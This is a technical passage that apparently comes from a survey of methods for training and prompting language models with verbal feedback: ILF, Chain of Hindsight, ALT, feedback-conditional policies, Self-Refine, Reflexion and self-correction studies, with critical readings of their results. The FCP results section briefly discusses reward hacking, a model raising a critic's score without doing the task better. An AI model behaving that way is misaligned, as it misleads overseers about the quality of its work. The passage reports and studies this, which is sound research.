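A model told to improve a summary may do so without a critique. To measure this effect, Scheurer and colleagues had FeedME rewrite its drafts with no feedback. Evaluators preferred these rewrites to the drafts 59.4 ± 2.1% of the time. Adding the critique raised the figure to 63.9 ± 2.0%, and selecting the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1 ± 1.9%. Asking for another version therefore accounted for about half of the 19-point gain over an even split.

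The critique made a larger difference to the fault it described. Rewrites without feedback fixed the most important problem 30.8 ± 2.1% of the time, compared with 49.6 ± 2.2% for refinements that used the critique and 57.4 ± 2.2% after selection. These figures describe the refinements, not the fine-tuned model. No baseline fine-tuned GPT-3 on rewrites made without critiques, so the experiments don't show how much of ILF's final result depends on human feedback.

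### Repeated rounds

All the main results come from a single round. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran up to three rounds with 100 refinements in each. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements. They then fine-tuned one copy of the resulting model on 100 more refinements of the original drafts, and another copy on 100 refinements of its own new summaries, based on new critiques. Evaluators preferred the second copy's summaries 53.2 ± 1.9% of the time.

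This small advantage disappeared against a fairer baseline, GPT-3 trained from scratch on an equal number of first-round refinements all at once. Continued fine-tuning won 49.4 ± 1.9% of comparisons with this baseline after two rounds and 50.9 ± 1.9% after three. When the researchers pooled the refinements from the different rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from scratch, it won 48.9 ± 1.9% with two rounds of data and 55.6 ± 1.9% with three.

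They suggest that later rounds produce better data, but that a model trained on one round after another forgets what it learned earlier. Forgetting would explain the three-round results, but not why pooling two rounds brought no benefit. Differences in training settings could also have contributed. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper that combines the summarisation and code studies, still calls for more extensive experiments on repeated rounds.

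### Results on code

Code has an advantage over summaries as a test of ILF because unit tests can select refinements without a judge's opinion. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono and MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. The model attempted each task 30 times and never solved 321 of the tasks. Annotators chose one failed program per task, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few changes as possible. After quality checks, 195 sets of program, critique and repair remained.

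In one example, the task was to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but the program added the three lowest numbers, positive or not. The critique was that the program needed to ignore negative numbers and zero, and the refined program filtered them out before sorting.

CodeGen-Mono was poor at using such critiques without training. Given ten attempts at each repair, it succeeded on 13.8% of tasks with the right critique and 4.0% with a critique of a different program, so it made some use of the content. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy as a refinement model, using the human repairs for 44 tasks. Given critiques for another 128 tasks, this model produced at least one passing program for 78 of them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on those 78 programs, with only the task descriptions as input.

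The table gives results on 100 separate test tasks. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The ten-point gain in pass@1 over the untrained model is large for 78 examples. The three-point lead over human repairs is less convincing, since the test set had only 100 tasks and the paper gives no error estimates. Fine-tuning on MBPP's own solutions may have worked poorly because CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to more of them. When an OpenAI model wrote both the critiques and the refinements, pass@1 was only 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt.

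### What the fine-tuned model never sees

Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques used to make the final model, with 44 used to train the refinement model and 78 to produce the final model's training examples. But people had written critiques for all 128 tasks meant to supply those examples. For the other 50 tasks, none of the 30 refinements attempted per task passed the tests, so those critiques had no effect on the final model. Refinements also succeeded less often when a critique described several bugs, so the most informative critiques were among the most likely to go unused.

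As Song and colleagues point out, a refinement with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the gradient when no baseline is subtracted from the reward, so the model learns nothing from failed refinements. Reinforcement learning methods with a baseline can instead make such refinements less probable.

The summarisation version has a different problem. It always keeps the highest-scoring of the five refinements, even if all five are bad. On the validation posts, the selected refinement failed to fix the most important fault about 43% of the time. If the training posts were similar, GPT-3 learned to imitate many summaries that still had the fault the annotator pointed out.

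Even a successful refinement carries less information than the critique behind it. The corrected library summary contains the word "May", but nothing marks it as the correction. Training on the summary makes "May" more likely and leaves less probability for "March" and every other alternative at that point, without identifying "March" as the mistake. The model could learn to check dates from many such examples, but its training data never includes the instruction to do so. Scheurer and colleagues tried training GPT-3 to write the critique first and then the refinement. This scored 26.1 ± 1.7% in the second evaluation, ten points below ordinary ILF, which they attribute to the greater difficulty of producing both. Other methods keep the critique in the model's input during training.

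Later researchers have dropped some parts of the original ILF method. Stronger models can refine text from a prompt alone, and in 2024 Chen and colleagues reported using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training a separate refinement model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), which Scheurer and colleagues count as a use of ILF, a language model also writes the critiques. Recent work mainly uses ILF as the rejection-sampling method against which newer methods are compared. Song and colleagues report that it does worse than methods that subtract a baseline from the reward. Their version uses critiques from a language model and refinements from the policy itself, so the comparison tests the effect of imitating only successes and provides little evidence about the value of human critics.

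## Can a model be trained to answer according to the feedback it is given?

ILF needs a person or a model to rewrite a criticised answer before training can use it. Another family of methods trains on the original answer, good or bad, and places the feedback in front of it. The model learns to write the summary that put the meeting in March when the library minutes come with the words "a summary with the wrong month", and one that says May when they come with "an accurate summary". After training, the model receives new minutes with the words "an accurate summary" and should produce an accurate one.

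The idea comes from earlier work in reinforcement learning. In hindsight experience replay (2017), an agent that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. The Decision Transformer (2021) learns to produce actions given the total reward that followed them, and is given a high target reward when it is used. The methods below replace the goal or the target reward with words.

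### Chain of Hindsight

Chain of Hindsight puts two answers to the same prompt into one training text. For the library minutes, that text could continue:

> A bad summary is: The meeting took place in March. A good summary is: The meeting took place in May.

The software picks a template at random for each pair. Some templates start with the preferred answer and others with the worse one. Some are requests ("give me a better summary") or descriptions of the assistant ("you are a helpful assistant"). One template in the published list labels the preferred answer "bad" and the other "good", presumably by mistake.

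The model reads the whole text, but training only raises the probability of the answers. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the tokens of the text, and $m_i$ is 1 for a token in an answer and 0 for a token in a template phrase, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid z_{<i})$$

Liu and colleagues leave the template tokens out of the loss because learning to write them would make the model's own answers worse. The paper is not entirely clear about which answers the loss includes, because the formula covers both answers but the loss is averaged over the last one in the description of training.

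The two answers in a preference pair are often nearly identical, so the model can predict most of the second by copying the first instead of using the feedback. Copying the March summary, for example, would predict every word of the May summary except the one that distinguishes them. Training therefore hides a random 0% to 5% of the preceding tokens. It also mixes in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

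At inference, the prompt includes the word "Good" with no worse answer before it. Templates that start with the preferred answer prepare the model for this. The other templates teach it to improve on an answer it can see. Liu and colleagues tested this ability by asking for a summary and then for two improved versions. The model's summaries got better with each request, while those of a model trained with PPO did not.

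The main experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, and 75 hired evaluators. On summaries, the evaluators preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons and PPO in 30.8%, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage. The rest were ties. In dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight also beat conditional fine-tuning, which places a feedback token before a single answer, by 42.3% to 29.6% on summaries. Seeing answers in pairs therefore seems to have helped. On smaller models, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

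The varied wording contributed little, as one would expect from templates that express a ranking without giving reasons for it. When evaluators compared the full method with a version that used only binary good-or-bad feedback, they called 74.3% of the comparisons ties, preferring the full method in 15.1% and the binary version in 10.6%. The binary version also beat PPO, by 42.4% to 32.1%.

### Repeating the process with ALT

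Chain of Hindsight learns from a fixed collection of answers. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, proposed a method called ALT that collects new answers as the model improves:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A feedback provider attaches a piece of text to each answer.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each answer given the prompt and its text.
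4. The model writes new answers with the most desirable text, such as "nontoxic", in its input, and the process repeats.

In two of the experiments, a scoring model provided the feedback. Software sorted its scores into five levels and replaced them with words, which ran from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" for toxicity and from "Horrible" to "Excellent" for summaries. An earlier method, Quark, uses much the same training loop but marks the five levels with new tokens that have no prior meaning. Comparing the two methods shows what familiar words add when the underlying scores are the same.

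Verbal feedback helped ALT outperform Quark at both reducing toxicity and summarizing Reddit posts. In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and Google's Perspective API scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The highest score for each prompt averaged 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. In the summarization experiment, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to a PPO model's 50% of the time, and preferred Quark's to the PPO model's 36% of the time.

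The comparisons with PPO are less reliable. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report 62% less toxicity with ALT than with PPO, but PPO's score came from an earlier paper that used an older version of the Perspective API. When they rescored Quark with the newer version, its average fell from the published 0.196 to 0.148, so PPO's might have fallen too. They also say that ALT matched PPO on summaries with about 20% of the training data, but this is a share of the prompts, and ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten.

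For dialogue, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose one of four descriptions for each answer, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Training increased the number of answers in the best category by 49% and halved the number in the worst. A comparison model that received the same descriptions encoded as strings of numbers also became less harmful, but partly by refusing to answer or giving unrelated replies.

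"Excellent" and "nontoxic" are labels, so these results do not involve verbal feedback in the strict sense. Only one version of ALT used real critiques, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote as free comments on the summaries. This version failed, since after six rounds GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's just 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found contradictory comments on the same summary and suspect that this inconsistency caused the failure. Free comments also rarely repeat, so the model may have seen too few examples of the kind of comment it was given when used.

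### The posterior behind the feedback-conditional policy

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues reported better results with free text. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) starts from a probability calculation. A reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a critic then writes feedback $f$ with probability $p_{\text{env}}(f\mid x,y)$. Someone who sees only the prompt and the feedback can use Bayes' rule to work out which answer the critic was probably reading:

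$$P(y\mid x,f)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{env}}(f\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p_{\text{env}}(f\mid x,y')}$$

FCP trains a model to sample from the posterior distribution of answers given the feedback. An answer has a high posterior probability if the reference policy is likely to write it and the critic is likely to respond to it with that feedback.

Suppose the reference policy writes only two summaries of the library minutes, a correct one that says May (probability 0.2) and a faulty one that says March (probability 0.8). The table gives invented probabilities for three comments and the resulting posteriors.

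| Comment | Probability after the May summary | Probability after the March summary | Posterior for May | Posterior for March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate and clear" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "Clear and short" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "Clear, but the month is wrong" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

For "Accurate and clear", the products are 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 for the right month and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for March. Dividing 0.12 by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.75, so asking for an accurate summary raises the probability of the right month from 0.2 to 0.75. The probability of March is still 0.25 because this critic sometimes misses the error. "Clear and short" is equally likely after either summary, so asking for it leaves the probability of the right month at 0.2.

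The last row shows how FCP differs from an ordinary request for a revision. A chatbot user who writes "the month is wrong" wants the month corrected, but an FCP model given this comment should write a wrong month, because the comment describes the answer it should produce. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such policies as treating feedback as a goal, while its own method treats feedback as a state, which helps determine whether the task has been achieved. Tayal and colleagues describe feedback-conditioned modelling as training on an input, a critique of a first response and a revised response. This fits training a model to revise text, but neither ALT nor FCP uses a revised response.

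### Why the loss is ordinary fine-tuning

A model can't sample from the posterior directly, because $p_{\text{env}}(f\mid x,y)$ depends on the complete answer and so can't guide the choice of each token. FCP therefore trains a policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f)$ to approximate the posterior. The training objective depends on the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Luo and colleagues show that minimising the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,P)$, for a favourable comment $f^+$ is the same as reinforcement learning with the reward $\log p_{\text{env}}(f^+\mid x,y)$ and a KL penalty of strength 1. But this reward requires the probability that the critic would write exactly that comment about each new answer, which a human critic cannot supply.

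The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, avoids this problem. As in the derivation of ILF, minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target distribution, which here is the posterior. Those samples are not available directly, but averaging over feedback in proportion to how often the critic writes it removes that difficulty. Drawing a comment and then an answer that fits it gives the same joint distribution as drawing an answer and then a comment on it, which is easy to do. The objective becomes

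$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim p_{\text{env}}(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f)\big]$$

The reference policy writes an answer, the critic comments on it, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of that answer given the prompt and the comment. Nobody has to decide whether the comment is favourable. Bad answers are useful too, since the model learns from them what unfavourable comments mean.

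The result guarantees the right behaviour only for feedback that can occur in the training data. If the reference policy almost never writes an excellent answer, purely favourable comments will be rare. Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it learns from mixed comments, just as an image generator trained on separate images of bananas and surfers can draw a banana surfing. Their experiments do not test this effect on its own.

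### Training offline and then online

In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, wrote eight answers to each problem. GPT-5-nano acted as the critic. It wrote a casual comment in the style of a user, a more formal one in the style of a reviewer, and then a score from 0 to 10. The main experiments used the reviewer's comments. Each comment came before the problem in the model's input, with special tokens marking its beginning and end.

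Then, in each cycle of the online stage, the software draws a favourable comment from a pool, and the model writes answers with that comment in its input. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each answer, and fine-tuning pairs the answer with the new comment instead of the one that prompted it. If the model receives "Accurate and clear" but writes "March" in its summary, GPT-5-nano will probably object, and training will pair that summary with the objection.

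In an idealised version of the library example, each round makes the policy favour the May summary more strongly. The odds of May against March start at 1 to 4. The critic writes "Accurate and clear" 12 times as often about the May summary, so the offline posterior has odds of 3 to 1. If the model then samples under that comment and fits the new posterior exactly, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97 for May. After $n$ online rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{env}}^{\,n+1}$. Reinforcement learning with $\log p_{\text{env}}$ as the reward would give the same policy with a KL penalty of strength $1/(n+1)$. In theory, then, the online stage optimises a scalar reward under a penalty that weakens each round, even though nobody calculates the reward. Real training takes a few gradient steps per round and will only roughly follow this pattern.

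### Results on reasoning problems

Luo and colleagues tested the method on five maths and three general reasoning benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on correct answers, and GRPO used the scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its comments.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
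| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP with the online stage | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage did worse than discarding wrong answers. Most of the gain in maths came from the online stage, which brought FCP level with GRPO. FCP's lead of 0.3 points means little, because one of the five benchmarks, the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 questions, and a single question moves the overall average by about 0.7 points. FCP scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 (25.0% to 20.0%) but lower on AIME 2025 (7.5% to 13.3%). Training settings mattered more than the choice between the two methods. FCP averaged only 35.3% with a smaller batch of prompts per round.

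GRPO learned from the same critic's scores, so the comparison shows that comments can work about as well as scores when both come from the same critic. It does not show how FCP compares with GRPO when a program checks the answers, as is common in maths.

During training, GPT-5-nano scored FCP's answers lower than GRPO's, although accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The gap is consistent with that explanation, but GRPO's higher scores came with no clear loss of accuracy, so the evidence for harmful reward hacking is weak.

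### What the model does with the comment

The comments strongly affect the model's behaviour. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the input included a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it included a fully negative one. Code appeared in 22.7% of answers with the positive comment and in 74.3% with a comment that mentioned unnecessary code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the model, scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment it was given, and wrote no code.

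The positive comment added less than 5 points to the untrained model's score of 63.8%, while the negative one removed almost 47. If the trained model matched the posterior, the gain would be much larger. GPT-5-nano had the correct answer to each problem, so it should rarely have praised a wrong conclusion, and almost all the probability under "correct conclusion" should belong to correct answers. Luo and colleagues prove that with a perfect critic, all of it would. But the trained model has no answer key. It can learn to associate "correct" with careful working, but that doesn't enable it to solve a problem beyond its ability, which is much harder than writing a wrong answer on request.

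Favourable comments can also encourage the wrong quality. The critic often praised answers for being concise, and when the online stage used such comments, answers became steadily shorter and the loss became unstable. Short answers received comments about brevity, and training then linked those comments to even shorter answers. The idealised calculation above shows how a mild preference can build up. If the critic calls a short answer concise twice as often as a long one, the odds in favour of the short answer double every round and are about 1,000 times higher after ten. Once Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as they do with GRPO.

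### Does FCP avoid scores and filtering?

Luo and colleagues say that FCP matches its rivals "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This is true of the loss, which contains only text and gives every training example the same weight. It is not true of the whole experiment:

- **Correctness decides which answers enter training.** The offline stage drops every problem for which the eight answers are all correct or all wrong. From each remaining problem, it takes one correct answer and one incorrect answer.
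- **The critic has an answer key.** GPT-5-nano's instructions include the reference answer and ask it to compare the final results.
- **Scores identify the favourable comments.** The pool used in the online stage comes from the critic's scores out of 10.
- **A further filter removes comments about length**, to prevent the collapse described above.

Selecting answers also changes the distribution the model learns. Taking one correct and one incorrect summary of the library minutes would replace the reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.5 each. This would raise the posterior for May under "Accurate and clear" from 0.75 to 0.92. The balanced data helps by giving the model more examples of success than it would produce by itself, but the model no longer learns the posterior in the derivation.

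Some of these steps may be unnecessary. A user could write a favourable comment by hand, so the pool would not need scores. Without a reference answer, though, the critic would make more mistakes about correctness, and none of the reported experiments measures how much accuracy FCP would lose. That matters because Luo and colleagues present the method as especially suitable for tasks where answers are hard to check.

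### Predicting the critique instead of the answer

The same records of a question, an answer and a critique can train a model in another way. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write the critique after reading the question and the answer. At use, the model simply answers questions, without writing a critique first. The three kinds of fine-tuning differ in what the model reads and what it learns to write:

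| Method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Question | Answer |
| Critique fine-tuning | Question and answer | Critique |
| FCP | Question and critique | Answer |

Critique fine-tuning on 50,000 detailed critiques from GPT-4o raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six maths benchmarks from 37.4% to 48.6%. The best version of supervised fine-tuning reached 38.2%. Training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions gave only 36.8%, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from copying the stronger model's mathematics. The gap between training on critiques and training on GPT-4o's answers was smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in maths, which scored 57.1% with critiques and 50.4% with answers.

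The quality of the critiques affected the result, but they did not need to be perfect. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the maths model scored 52.0%, about 5 points lower than with GPT-4o's critiques but still above the 50.4% from imitating GPT-4o's answers. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%.

When Luo and colleagues applied critique fine-tuning to the comments they had collected for FCP, Qwen2.5-7B's average on their five benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The comments were deliberately coarse. Luo and colleagues had instructed GPT-5-nano to describe each answer with adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong or how to improve it. A typical comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." A model that learns to write detailed critiques of maths solutions practises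 mathematics, because such critiques work through the steps. Learning to write strings of adjectives gives it no such practice, and may weaken its habit of working through problems.

The fall to 9.1% shows that critique fine-tuning is a poor way to use coarse comments, but not that FCP is better when critiques are detailed. Luo and colleagues did not test FCP on detailed critiques, and it may have difficulty with them. If an answer of 15 received the critique "Step 3 should give 12", FCP would train the model to write 15 after reading that the result should be 12. When the model is used, someone would also have to supply detailed praise for an answer that doesn't exist yet. General praise such as "correct and clear" is easier to use as a condition because it suits any question, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

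## What can verbal feedback do while the weights stay fixed?

ILF, Chain of Hindsight and the feedback-conditional policy all need access to a model's weights, which users of commercial models usually don't have. But anyone can put a critique into a prompt, and Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, generate the critique automatically. They can bring large gains when the model can easily check its own work, or when an external signal shows whether an attempt succeeded. Without either condition, the models of 2023 often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

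### Self-Refine

In Self-Refine, a single model writes a draft, critiques it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. The example critiques identify a particular fault and propose a remedy, which worked better than general advice in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

```
Self-Refine(input):
    output  = model(drafting prompt, input)
    history = [output]
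    for round = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        critique = model(critique prompt, input, output)
        if stopping_rule(critique, round):
            return output
        add critique to history
        output = model(rewriting prompt, input, history)
        add output to history
```

The model sees all its earlier versions and critiques, to help it avoid repeating a mistake. The process can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the critique contains a signal, such as a high enough score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds.

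In the library example, the model reads the minutes and writes the summary that puts the meeting in March. It then receives the critique prompt with the minutes and the summary, and might write, "The second sentence has the wrong month. The minutes are dated 12 May, so change March to May." The rewriting prompt adds this critique, and the model writes a summary with the right month. The model finds nothing to change in its second critique, so the loop ends after four model calls. If the first critique had been "The summary is clear and accurate", the loop would have ended after two calls with March still in the summary.

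Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The table shows the score for a single answer, then an arrow, then the score after refinement.

| Task | Measure (%) | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
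| Inventing an acronym for a title | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Writing text that contains 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts included | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Solving school maths problems | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

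Madaan and colleagues put the average gain at about 20 percentage points, but the tasks scored by preference inflate this figure. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of the time and its original replies won the other 25.4%. The difference of 49.2 points is counted as the gain, although the refined replies beat an even split by 24.6 points. Blind human comparisons of 150 dialogues also favoured refinement, by 47.6% to 19.7%, but the judges were the researchers themselves.

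The maths scores hardly changed because the model rarely detected its errors. ChatGPT got about 25% of the problems wrong, but its critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of all the problems, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 less than one.

Bad critiques also caused most of the failures the researchers examined by hand. Of 35 failed refinements in maths and code optimisation, 61% followed a critique that proposed the wrong fix, and 33% followed one that misidentified where the error was. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6% of cases.

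Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the share of required concepts that appeared in the text rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one rewrite, 46.7% after two and 49.7% after three. The quality of acronyms went up and down, since a version that was easier to pronounce could be worse in another respect. One series of four acronyms scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The software therefore kept the highest-scoring acronym instead of the last one.

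A weaker open model, Vicuna-13B, could write drafts but often repeated them unchanged when asked to revise them, even when given a good critique. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's maths solutions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of such problems from scratch, so starting from a poor draft seems to have lowered its accuracy.

### Reflexion

Self-Refine revises one piece of text, while Reflexion suits tasks that an agent can attempt again from the beginning, such as a game or a programming problem. In Reflexion, a language model called the actor makes the attempts. After each failure, a language model with a different prompt writes a lesson, in a step called self-reflection. The evaluator can be a model, a rule or a program.

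```
Reflexion(task):
    memory = []
    repeat:
        attempt = actor(task, memory)
        result  = evaluator(attempt)
        if result is success, or no trials are left:
            return attempt
        lesson = self_reflection(attempt, result, memory)
        add lesson to memory
        if memory is over its limit:
            delete the oldest lesson
```

Shinn and colleagues give an example from AlfWorld, the text game about household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds a mug on a desk that also has a lamp, but goes to look for a lamp elsewhere and fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the next trial, it walks to desk 1, picks up the mug and switches on the lamp. The reflection corrects the plan and also records where the lamp is. The lamp's location is useful only because the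 game puts everything back in the same place for the next trial.

The table gives the main results and the outside signal available in each task:

| Task | Signal from outside the model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | The game reports when a task is complete, and a fixed rule detects loops and overlong attempts | About 22 points lower | 130 of 134 tasks |
| HotPotQA | Software compares each answer with the correct one | 39% | 51% |
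| HumanEval | A Python interpreter runs the program on tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |

On AlfWorld, the actor was GPT-3 with ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between written thoughts and actions. The ReAct baseline could also retry failed tasks, but it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while Reflexion continued to solve new tasks over 12 trials. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the difference. The result of 130 solved tasks comes from runs that used the fixed rule as the evaluator instead of a language model.

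The HotPotQA figures are for GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia on 100 questions. When the prompt already contained the relevant passages, accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong according to the answer key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. That advantage does not account for the whole gain, however. In a separate comparison, an agent given both the record of its last attempt and a written reflection on it scored 8 points higher than an agent given only the record.

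HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and the figures are pass@1 scores for GPT-4. The model writes up to six tests for each problem and reflects on any failures. Tayal and colleagues credit the 91% to "verbal self-reflection alone", but this leaves out the executed tests, which show what the program does on the tested inputs even when the model is mistaken about it.

The quality of the model's own tests limits Reflexion. On MBPP, GPT-4's score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop ended once a program passed, so these errors were not corrected.

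Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and reflections separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% on its first attempt. Reflections without tests lowered this to 52%, because the model had no way to identify the programs that were already correct and broke some of them. Tests without reflections left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Eight points is only four problems here, but the pattern fits the HotPotQA result, with the tests preventing harmful changes and the reflections helping the model make useful ones.

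Reflexion did not help everywhere. A small open model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, where an agent has to find products in an online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the reflections were unhelpful and the agent was not improving.

### Self-correction without outside signals

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the apparent success of self-correction on reasoning problems came from answer keys. In their experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In one version, the software stopped the loop once the answer matched the key. In the other, which they call "intrinsic self-correction", whether the answer changed depended only on the model's own abilities.

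The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with an answer key | Revised alone, one round | Revised alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
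| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, no model improved on any benchmark, though some of the losses were small and the GPT-4 tests used only 100 or 200 questions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

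A little arithmetic shows why the answer key makes such a difference. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-s)+(1-a)f$$

so revision helps only if $f/s > a/(1-a)$. The answer key sets $s$ to zero, and then even occasional fixes raise the score. Without it, strong models face a high bar. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so its rate of fixing wrong answers had to be more than 21 times its rate of spoiling right ones. Spoiling just 5% of the right answers would cost 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 points available from fixing every error.

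The wording of the request for review also affected the results. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, lost 3.5 points on GSM8K in one round when asked to report any serious problems, but only half a point when asked to verify its answer and explain. Llama-2, an open model, lost 18.5 and 4 points with the same two requests. None of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried improved the results.

Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in one of Self-Refine's better results. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the drafting prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, but the critique prompt instructed it to identify the missing ones. When they reran the experiment with a version of GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added an instruction to the drafting prompt to include every concept, first drafts covered 81.8%, and revision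 lowered this to 75.1%.

### When self-correction should work

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the conflicting results and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompting alone. It identified three conditions under which self-correction works.

The first condition is that checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. The library summary nearly meets this condition, since the model can compare each sentence with the minutes.

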